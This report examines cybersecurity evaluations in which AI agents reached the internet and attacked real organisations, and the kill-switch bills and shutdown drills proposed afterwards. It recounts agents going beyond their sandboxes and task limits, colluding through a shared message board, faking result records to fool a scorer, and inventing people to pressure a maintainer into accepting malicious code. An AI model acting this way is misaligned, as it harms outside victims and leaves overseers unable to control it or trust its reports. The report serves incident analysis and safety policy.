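### Why the tests remove safeguards

Developers test a model's hacking ability before release to learn what protections the public version will need. The model runs as an agent, working through many steps on its own with tools such as a command line. In a common type of test called "capture the flag", testers hide secret text on another machine and the agent has to break in and retrieve it.

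Commercial models usually come with filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Testers switch these off because a blocked model would score badly even if it were capable of the task. The main protection left is the "sandbox", a computing environment that is supposed to keep the model away from other systems. Testers may not notice a gap in the sandbox until a model gets through it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

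Two OpenAI models took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and the other was an unnamed research model that it never meant to release. In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI explained that it had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack.

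The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install the programs they needed from a shared internal software store. OpenAI chose this arrangement partly because it seemed safer than letting them download from public sites. The store had flaws that nobody knew about, and agents used them to reach the internet. The agents also used the store to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

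The best count of the agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on the research model.

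From 11 to 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the units that process data for Hugging Face. They took passwords and digital keys, downloaded four private collections of code and gained administrator access to part of the company's infrastructure. They also used an account at another, unnamed company and broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service.

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers online. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. They had worked out the secret text they needed, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. The scorer did not check this, so they could have passed without accessing Hugging Face.

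METR's explanation is the more detailed of the two and draws on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. There was too much material for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, and warned that this model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. According to both explanations, the agents attacked a real company to do well in a test.

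Luck may have limited the damage. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

### The missed warnings

OpenAI's own timeline shows several points at which it could have stopped the tests.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and notices forbidden internet access during training. |
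| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym test and advise that the test can continue. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the software store. Staff discover that someone has taken administrator control of it. |
| 6 July | OpenAI starts a rebuilt store with the known weakness closed. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
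| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an attacker has broken in. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the ExploitGym tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

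Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. OpenAI connected it to its own safety test nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered the link when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because they had been taken in the break-in.

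Restarting the tests on 7 July was probably the most damaging decision. OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, but the incident-response managers had not understood that agents were communicating with each other. The company has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

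An abort criterion could have helped. If OpenAI had decided beforehand to end the test at any sign of agents working around their sandbox, the staff on call on 27 June would not have had to judge whether this case was serious enough.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, about three months before anyone noticed.

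The models were playing capture the flag in a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside contractor. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four of the runs, the simulated target company had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated company, so it attacked the real one, took passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious harm.

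In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and Mythos 5 used passwords from it to get into more of that company's systems. In the last case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

According to Anthropic, the models left their test environment through a connection that was already open, and the company found no deliberate attempt to escape. Fortune (2026), however, reported that the models "broke out". Checking every connection before the tests would have taken very little effort and would probably have revealed that one had been left open by mistake.

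Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had found all three cases by 24 July. It began notifying the organisations on 27 July. By 30 July, when it published its findings, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Unlike most test accidents, these were reported with a count of the runs that caused no known harm. The accidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and many of those may not have had an open connection. The risk in a run with an open connection could be much higher.

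### A test with the internet switched on

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from their sandbox to get online. The access was meant to let them download tools and to make the test resemble a real attacker's situation. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters. Nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet, according to a summary of the institute's technical report by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

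In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert.

Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's long campaign, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

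The activity began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the test as it ran. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and staff ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert.

AISI said it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Tests of earlier models that passed without incident are weak evidence that a test of a more capable one will be safe.

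### The set-up or the models?

Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. OpenAI, however, concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

The agents could reach real organisations because of how the tests were set up. The tests caused the harm, since the agents were running only because someone was testing them. The set-up also helps to explain why OpenAI's agents looked for another way to pass. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be attacked in the intended way.

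Those 198 tasks are 22 per cent of the set but made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solvable one. Time may explain part of the difference. Agents may have worked longest on the hardest tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with more time were more likely to join the board.

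The set-up explains less well what some models did once they had evidence that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar was set to 2026. The research model stopped when it found that its target had no connection to the exercise.

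All three models were falsely told that there was no internet access, but they responded differently, which suggests that the model matters. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, although that model had already broken into a real company by then. Anthropic also acknowledged that three incidents in different scenarios are not a controlled comparison.

OpenAI's agents were instructed to use only one specified weakness. METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in to help the other agents. At least 96 of the records that METR examined also contained faked results, apparently from agents' small trials of a way to fool the scorer. Testers rely on such records to find out what a model did, so faking them could become a serious problem if models get better at it.

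Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's own account, described the agent more mildly, saying it "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). This is compatible with METR's findings, because an agent can know that a system is off limits without wanting to damage it. AISI's evidence is harder to interpret. Some of its tasks wrongly implied that there was no legitimate solution, but in other runs agents had the instructions they needed and still targeted real people. AISI could not tell when, or whether, the agents recognised that those people were real.

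Training partly caused the models' behaviour. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded the research model for probing the systems around it, and that this probing became more common as training went on. The model had also trained during the weeks when agents were using the earlier message board, so the behaviour that caused the July accident may have come partly from a fault that staff left uncorrected in May.

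In experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside the task when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers, and it called some of these results preliminary. If they are roughly right, a model can be far more dangerous in a test than in ordinary use, and much of what looks like bad conduct depends on the test conditions.

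Isolation is the better place to start for protecting outsiders during tests. A secure sandbox would have kept Hugging Face safe however the agents behaved. Better behaviour by the models matters more after release, when customers routinely connect them to the internet.

Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected the companies of advertising how powerful their models were. That is hard to believe in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Unlike these commentators, one of the METR investigators wrote in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

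### What the testers changed

OpenAI removed the shared software store from its research sandboxes. It now requires high-risk tests to run in virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, behind two independent layers of network controls. A single faulty barrier should no longer be enough to let an agent out. Keeping tests apart from live systems is an old remedy, but an AI agent may actively search for gaps in the barriers.

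The company also expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it made this claim in hindsight, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert might not have prevented the break-in, since staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

A new rule for responding to alerts addresses that problem more directly. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, so they no longer need proof of danger to stop a test.

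Stopping the models also took longer than it should have. OpenAI had reports by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. It is now developing a tool to halt any type of test across the company.

Anthropic promised to monitor its test records continuously and to check contractors more strictly. It also suggested the simpler remedy of telling a model exactly which systems it may attack. Training then stopped temporarily, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

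AISI will no longer give agents internet access by default and will require a reason each time it grants access. It is building monitoring that can block an action during a test, and adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution. These checks take little effort and may remove one of the pressures that pushed agents towards real targets.

Arrangements for telling victims remain less developed. OpenAI's new procedure is meant to establish who decides when to notify affected organisations, but each tester is still writing its own rules. Advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) said OpenAI's report did not settle what standards the whole industry should adopt.

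METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic and AISI planned to have METR review their incidents.

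METR's review at OpenAI shows how limited such a review can be. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed the questions with them and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR said the report noted any removal that hid something important. But the agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, so the investigators could not examine why staff let the test continue in June and restarted it in July.

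## What would a live rehearsal of an AI shutdown put at risk?

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, wants "fire drills" in which all advanced AI services stop for five minutes every six months. It made the suggestion in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a post that appears to date from 2023, and said companies that do not comply should face penalties.

ControlAI models the drill on tests of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators check with an hourly message. Those messages leave the hotline working, but the drill would cut off whatever people were doing with AI at the time. ControlAI wants each company to be able to halt its own models and governments to be able to halt several companies at once. The drill would halt all the companies together, the widest possible stop within the industry.

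### The bills and the Californian plan

The main shutdown proposals in the United States do not include a drill like this. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, would provide for a switch and the power to order its use. The Department of Homeland Security would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users or shut it down. The rules would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

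When writing the rules, the department would have to consider both the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving the work that depends on it to a backup.

The bill does not require drills. The department could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a serious incident had occurred, so it could not use that power for a rehearsal. Officials would inspect a company's compliance after such an order, so they might discover that the switch does not work only during a real emergency. They might add tests to the detailed rules, but the bill does not require them to.

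Its definition of a serious incident also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". If a rehearsal counts as structured testing, a company would not have to report that a model resisted being switched off during the rehearsal.

On 26 November Rep. Ted Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January. After that, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

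Two bills share the name AI Emergency Button Act. Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track his on 16 September, but this needed the consent of every senator and Rand Paul objected, as Anews reported in *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The objection stopped the fast-track attempt but did not defeat the bill. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced the other bill in the House on 24 September, according to McEachran.

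Kennedy would let the company that owns the model decide whether to use the switch. Under Lieu's bill the government could order a shutdown, but the company would still carry it out. A third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). One of the bill's two lead sponsors was rewriting it in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

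California has come closest to requiring tests. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required some developers to keep the ability to shut their models down fully. On 18 September 2026 he ordered officials and outside experts to recommend changes to state law by 16 November, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that they had to consider a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would check "on an ongoing basis". The order did not require any company to install one.

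*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, said that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and that companies should have verified procedures for carrying one out. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that independent bodies would test these procedures periodically, partly to make sure a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

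These recommendations are not binding, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Even if they become law, a company might be able to pass the test by shutting down an isolated copy of its model that serves no customers. The risks below come from rehearsing on the real service.

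### Ten minutes a year

Two five-minute stops a year would take AI services offline for ten minutes, or about 0.002 per cent of the time. A service that works 99.9 per cent of the time is already off for almost nine hours a year, more than 50 times as long.

This makes the proposal look almost harmless, and a customer with one AI provider would in fact lose little time to it. If that provider is normally off for nine hours a year, the drills add about 2 per cent to the total.

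Simultaneous drills at different providers would cause a much larger proportional increase in downtime for a customer who has prepared for outages. Suppose a company can switch between two providers, each off 0.1 per cent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are off together only 0.0001 per cent of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. Ten minutes of simultaneous drills a year would make that about 20 times as long.

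Two AI providers may rent computers from the same cloud company, so real failures are not completely unrelated. The 32-second figure is probably too low and the increase too high. But the customers most affected by the drill would still be those who had followed the usual advice. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told McEachran that organisations should avoid depending on a single provider and look for alternative models. A drill that stops every advanced service would leave only an older or smaller model outside the drill, ordinary software, or people doing the work by hand.

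The stop could also last longer than the planned five minutes. If services took another hour to recover each time, the total would be 130 minutes a year instead of ten.

### What real interruptions show

The US government has already had two AI models taken offline. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States. He used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu called this an awkward use of an export law and cited the episode as a reason for a proper shutdown power.

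The government acted after Amazon and other companies warned that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic said the order was based on a misunderstanding.

Lutnick's order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everyone to ensure it complied. The public lost Fable 5, while fewer people lost Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it widely. On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, starting with about 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order. Even then, Mythos 5 returned only to a vetted group of American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House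 Talks* (2026).

The 19-day suspension is weak evidence that stopping everything for five minutes would be harmless, even though ControlAI's drills, at ten minutes a year, would take more than 2,700 years to match its length. Both suspended models were new, so customers had had little time to come to rely on them, and the order did not affect Anthropic's older models or its competitors' services.

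The episode is more useful as evidence that an order to cut off some users can end up cutting off all of them. Access returned in stages over several days. A rehearsal meant to be partial could spread in the same way if a company could not quickly separate the users it had to cut off from the rest.

A run of failures in November 2026 gives a better idea of what happens when systems people depend on stop without warning. The failures hit ordinary computer systems, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'* reports that within about a week, Microsoft's email stopped working, the aviation regulator halted flights across the United States, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Marriott had major outages. An internal network at the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying, also failed.

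The agency blamed "scheduled routine maintenance", Apple blamed an update, and Microsoft blamed a hidden defect that overwhelmed its servers under certain loads. The aviation regulator changed its explanation several times, from a copper wire to a newly installed router, and the transportation secretary said the root cause was still unclear four days after flights stopped. If these accounts are right, planned work on one system can stop services that millions of people use, even when nobody intends to switch anything off.

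### What could go wrong

The strength of the evidence for the hazards of a shutdown rehearsal varies widely. In the table, "observed in AI" means the problem, or a closely related one, has occurred with AI systems. "Observed elsewhere" means it has occurred in other fields, and "conjectured" means it is a reasonable prediction with no known case.

| Hazard | Evidence | Closest known case |
|---|---|---|
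| Tasks stop half done | Observed elsewhere | Staff left emergency valves shut after a test at Three Mile Island |
| Services that depend on AI fail | Observed elsewhere | Computer failures halted US flights in November 2026 |
| People take a drill order for a real one | Observed elsewhere | Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 |
| People take a real order for a drill | Related mistake observed in AI | OpenAI staff let a hacking test continue after an alert in June 2026 |
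| Someone forges an order | Conjectured, though hijacked controls have been observed elsewhere | Hackers took over supermarket refrigerators in France |
| Services fail to restart properly | Conjectured, though failures under heavy load have been observed elsewhere | Microsoft's servers in November 2026 |
| Defences are weaker during the stop | Loss of defensive tools observed in AI, resulting attacks conjectured | The suspension of Mythos 5 |

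Stopping an agent partway through a job is more dangerous than interrupting a chatbot, whose user can ask again. Suppose an agent is moving a clinic's appointments to a new calendar, and the service stops after the agent has cancelled the old bookings but before it has finished making the new ones. If nobody notices, some patients will arrive to find they have no appointment. If the agent starts over after the drill, it may book some patients twice.

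Banks and other database users have long handled this by grouping several changes into a "transaction", so that either all of them take effect or none do. But an agent may send an email, pay a bill and edit a file in three different companies' systems, and no single database can undo all three.

This damage depends more on how many tasks are running than on how long the stop lasts. If, to use invented numbers, a million agent tasks were running when a drill began and one in 10,000 did damage when cut off, 100 tasks would do damage. A one-second stop could do almost as much harm as a five-minute stop if the agents could not resume where they left off.

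Announcing the rehearsal would let customers pause their agents beforehand, but many may be unable to do so reliably. McEachran reported that Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 per cent of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data security software and so has a commercial interest in the problem, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure.

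**Failures in dependent services.** Customers of other companies may not know that the products they use depend on an AI model. A travel agency might buy a booking system whose supplier uses AI to read emails from hotels. When the model stops, the agency's staff see only that confirmations have stopped arriving, and they may spend the five minutes looking for a fault in their own computers.

A visible failure is usually less dangerous than a silent one. In opposing Kennedy's bill, Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. If such software displays a clear error, the pharmacist can wait or check the prescription by hand, but if it stops issuing warnings, the pharmacist may assume the prescription is safe. This example is conjectural, but it shows why the average length of an outage is a poor measure of risk, since one badly designed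 product could do more harm in five minutes than thousands of well-designed ones.

**Staff could mistake the drill for an emergency.** In Hawaii, the officer sent a false alert because he believed the attack was real. A live AI rehearsal stops the service whether or not staff know it is a drill, so the mistake would start to cause problems when the five minutes are up. Staff who believe the emergency is real may refuse to switch the service back on. They might also take steps that are hard to reverse, such as cutting power to the machines, or tell customers to prepare for a long outage.

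A live rehearsal could also confuse the public. During the failures in November, officials said there was no cyberattack, but some experts doubted that so many systems had failed by coincidence. A reporter asked Newsom whether Californians should stock up on food and toilet paper. An unannounced shutdown of every major AI service at once would look even more like an attack. Announcing the drill would help, though people who missed the announcement could still be alarmed.

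**Staff might mistake an emergency for a drill.** Every successful drill would teach them that services come back after five minutes. If a real shutdown order arrived close to the date of a drill, they might assume the drill had been rescheduled and restart a dangerous model after five minutes.

OpenAI staff have already made a similar mistake, when they let a hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June. The alert was real, but they seem to have found it less alarming because they knew it came from a test. The mistake was not the same, because nobody had issued a shutdown order.

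A working kill switch would be valuable to anyone who wanted to cause disruption, such as a hostile government or a criminal demanding a ransom. An attacker would not need to break into an AI company if a forged order could persuade its staff to shut everything down.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies good reason to obey an emergency order before questioning it, because defying one could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day and an appeal would not suspend the order. The text includes no method for confirming that an order is genuine, though the department could add one in its rules. Leaving the decision to the company, as Kennedy wants, would remove the threat of forged government orders, but someone could still impersonate the chief executive.

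A drill could make a shutdown order easier to forge because staff would be expecting an unusual instruction. A forger could send a fake order shortly before the real one, or follow the real one with a fake order to stay offline. This is conjecture for AI, but attackers have misused remote control systems elsewhere. In October 2026, hackers took control of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling food and starting fires, according to the Los Angeles Times.

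Passwords and codes reduce this danger but create another. An AI company could shut down its AI on a valid order and then discover that nobody on duty could authenticate the instruction to restart, much as warning centre staff could not find their code word in 1971.

A mistaken order from a real official would be even harder to deal with because it would pass every check. Lieu's bill would give a company 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the department five days to respond, and no response would count as a refusal. The department could presumably withdraw an obvious mistake much sooner, but the bill has no quick procedure for this. California's experts recommended that the state cancel a shutdown order once the danger has passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

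**The restart could fail.** Switching a large service back on is more complicated than switching it off, because the company has to load the model onto many machines, reconnect them to the systems they work with and deal with the backlog of requests.

Clearing the backlog can take much longer than the stop itself. Suppose every request made during a five-minute stop waits in a queue, and the service can handle 10 per cent more than its normal load. It then clears one minute's worth of queued requests every ten minutes, so the queue takes 50 minutes to clear. With only 5 per cent to spare, it takes 100 minutes. Some users will give up, which shortens the queue, but software that automatically repeats failed requests may lengthen it.

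If every provider restarts at once, none of them can take the others' excess traffic. Heavy load can also expose hidden faults like those Microsoft described in November, so a service might come back briefly and then fail again.

A company may not know everything it has to restart after a rehearsal. OpenAI overlooked one version of its research model when it shut the family down in July. A similarly incomplete list could leave a small but important service off because nobody remembered to restart it.

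A live rehearsal could weaken cyber defences, because organisations use AI to find weaknesses in their software and to watch for intruders. During the suspension in June, the defenders of critical infrastructure lost access to Mythos 5. The government restored access for some of them before anyone else, which suggests that officials thought the loss mattered. It is still conjecture that the loss helped any attacker or caused harm.

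A drill would not necessarily stop the attackers' own tools. The FBI warned in November that criminals and state-backed hackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI hacking system, since at least August. People who have the right model can run such software on their own computers, where an order to a commercial provider would not affect it. California's report acknowledged that models already running on outside servers would be hard to disable, according to Al Bayan.

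Five minutes is not long to plan and carry out an attack from scratch, but if the drill took place at the same time every six months, attackers could prepare in advance and wait for the defences to go down. Keeping the time secret would remove that advantage, but people would be more likely to mistake the drill for an attack.

A rehearsal could also leave AI agents running unmonitored, perhaps only for seconds, if it stopped systems in the wrong order. Some companies use automated systems to monitor AI agents, and if those systems rely on an AI model, the shutdown could switch them off before the agents. Operators could avoid this by stopping the monitors last and restarting them first.

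### Would a short stop be tolerable?

Supporters of shutdown drills can point out that AI services already fail without warning, so a customer whose work would fail after five minutes without AI is already in danger. They can argue that a drill announced in advance and held at a quiet hour adds little to a risk that customers have already accepted.

This is a good argument for brief stops at one provider. Such a stop resembles an ordinary outage, customers can switch to a competitor while it lasts, and the extra ten minutes would add little to the year's total downtime. The argument is weaker for stopping every provider at once, because customers have much less experience of that. They may have coped with ordinary outages because another service was available.

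People who worry about embedded AI stress how little anyone knows about where it is running. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told McEachran that AI is on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, and that operators would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. Barlet warned that suddenly losing a model could disrupt work "overnight". Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, thought smaller companies were more exposed because many probably depend on the same few models and have less money for alternatives.

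All three work for companies that sell security products and were discussing an emergency shutdown that might last for days. An announced five-minute stop would be much milder. Their point about hidden dependence still applies, because customers can prepare only the systems they know use AI.

People also disagree about how much attention a kill switch deserves. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports switches that let people halt AI agents in an emergency. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called a kill switch "not enough" and preferred continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). The two ideas are compatible, since monitoring can show that something is wrong, but someone still has to be able to stop the agent.

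When ControlAI proposed the drill in 2023, most people used advanced AI by typing questions into a chatbot, and a five-minute stop would have been mainly an annoyance. Companies have since let AI agents change files, write software and spend money, so the same drill would now interrupt work that may not be safe to leave unfinished.

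## What would a live shutdown rehearsal reveal, and how could its risk be reduced?

A shutdown rehearsal would be worth some disruption if it revealed faults that companies could not find more safely. Live tests of other emergency systems suggest what it might find. A nationwide test of the US emergency broadcasting network exposed faults that weekly checks had missed. An empty spacecraft exploded during a test of its escape engines. Lithuania disconnected its power grid from most of its neighbours for ten hours without trouble.

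### The first nationwide alert test

The US Emergency Alert System is designed to let the president speak live to the whole country on radio and television. By 2011 no president had used it, and nobody had tested it nationwide. Stations checked their equipment weekly and monthly, but each check covered only part of the network.

FEMA sends a presidential alert by telephone line to several dozen main stations. Other stations pick up their broadcasts and repeat them, and the remaining stations pick up those repeats. On the afternoon of 9 November 2011, FEMA sent a 30-second alert down this whole chain, using the code for a real presidential message.

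According to the FCC's *Strengthening the Emergency Alert System (EAS)* (2013), 18 per cent of the 16,731 broadcasters and cable facilities that filed results did not receive the alert. Three of the 63 main stations failed to broadcast it. A malfunction near the top of the chain added a second set of coded signals, which garbled the sound for many stations further down.

Most stations in Oregon could not broadcast the full alert. The Portland station they relied on had no direct link to FEMA and took the message from a public radio channel instead. Its equipment then rejected the location code for Washington, D.C., and cut the alert off partway. A station could pass local tests for years without showing this fault, because a local test would not normally carry the D.C. code.

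The 82 per cent figure is uncertain because GAO found that only 61 per cent of broadcasters and cable operators had filed their results by January 2013, more than a year after the deadline. The share that received the alert could be anywhere from about 50 per cent, if none of the others received it, to about 89 per cent, if they all did. Of those that had filed, only 61 per cent said they had passed the alert on as required.

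FEMA then added main stations in Portland and Eugene, and the three stations that had failed got repaired or new equipment. In a second nationwide test in September 2016, 94 per cent of participants received the alert and 82 per cent passed it on, according to Next TV's *FCC Calls EAS Test A Success*. The FCC credited lessons from 2011 for part of the improvement. The comparison isn't exact, because the second test used a test code instead of the live one and tried a new online route.

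The 2011 test could have frightened people as badly as the Hawaii alert did. The organisers spent about two years preparing, ran two smaller trials in Alaska, and announced the date five months ahead. They also briefed the centres that answer 911 calls, and neither FEMA nor the FCC received any report of extra calls. When a severe storm hit Alaska on the day of the test, the FCC excused the state's stations from taking part so they could carry local weather warnings.

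### An explosion with nobody aboard

SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule has eight engines that can push it and its astronauts away from a failing rocket. On 20 April 2019, the company was about to fire these engines on a test stand at Cape Canaveral, using a capsule that had recently returned from an uncrewed flight to the International Space Station. The capsule exploded 100 milliseconds before the engines were due to fire, according to Fox Business' *SpaceX*.

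Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX points to leaky valve as culprit in Crew Dragon test accident* describes the preliminary findings. A one-way valve leaked while workers prepared the capsule, letting liquid oxidiser into tubes meant for helium. When the system pressurised, the helium drove the liquid back into the valve at high speed and the valve caught fire.

Engineers had used titanium safely in spacecraft for decades, and SpaceX said the metal's reaction with the oxidiser at high pressure "was not expected", as AmericaSpace's *Leaky Valve Blew Up Crew Dragon During Abort System Test, Says SpaceX* (2019) reported. So a review on paper would probably have missed the danger. The test destroyed the capsule but exposed a flaw that could have killed a crew.

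Business Insider's *A NASA official says the explosion of SpaceX's ship during a test* quotes the official as calling the explosion "a huge gift". NASA and SpaceX both had an interest in presenting the accident favourably, but the remark is reasonable. SpacePolicyOnline's *Check Valve Failure Caused SpaceX Anomaly* notes that SpaceX still had to test the escape system in flight before it could launch astronauts. That test might have revealed the flaw, but if the valve had happened not to leak, the first sign of trouble could have come in a real emergency.

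The test destroyed a SpaceX spacecraft and delayed the company's programme. NASA said that the capsule intended for the first crewed flight would replace the lost one in the escape test. SpaceX planned to replace the valves with burst disks, seals that stay shut until high pressure breaks them. A disk works only once, so engineers have to test others from the same batch instead of the one that will fly.

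### Ten hours alone

Until February 2025, Lithuania's electricity grid was part of a network whose frequency Russia controlled. The frequency is the rate at which the current alternates, and operators keep it steady by continuously matching supply to demand. Before leaving the network, Lithuania wanted to know whether it could keep the frequency steady by itself.

On Saturday 22 April 2023, Lithuania's grid operator, Litgrid, disconnected the lines to Latvia, Belarus and the Russian region of Kaliningrad from 11 a.m. to 9 p.m. Lithuanian power stations and cables from Poland and Sweden supplied the country during the test, according to BalticWind.EU's *Litgrid completed the isolated operation test of the Lithuanian electricity system*. Power Systems Technology's *Lithuania Conducts Successful Test to Disconnect from Russian Power Grid* (2023) reports that consumers did not notice the test.

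Litgrid had worked up to the main test in stages. It isolated part of the grid in 2020 and tried out an emergency link with Poland in 2021. In the two months before the test, it checked whether power stations could cope with large changes in frequency and prepared with electricity producers, distributors and priority customers.

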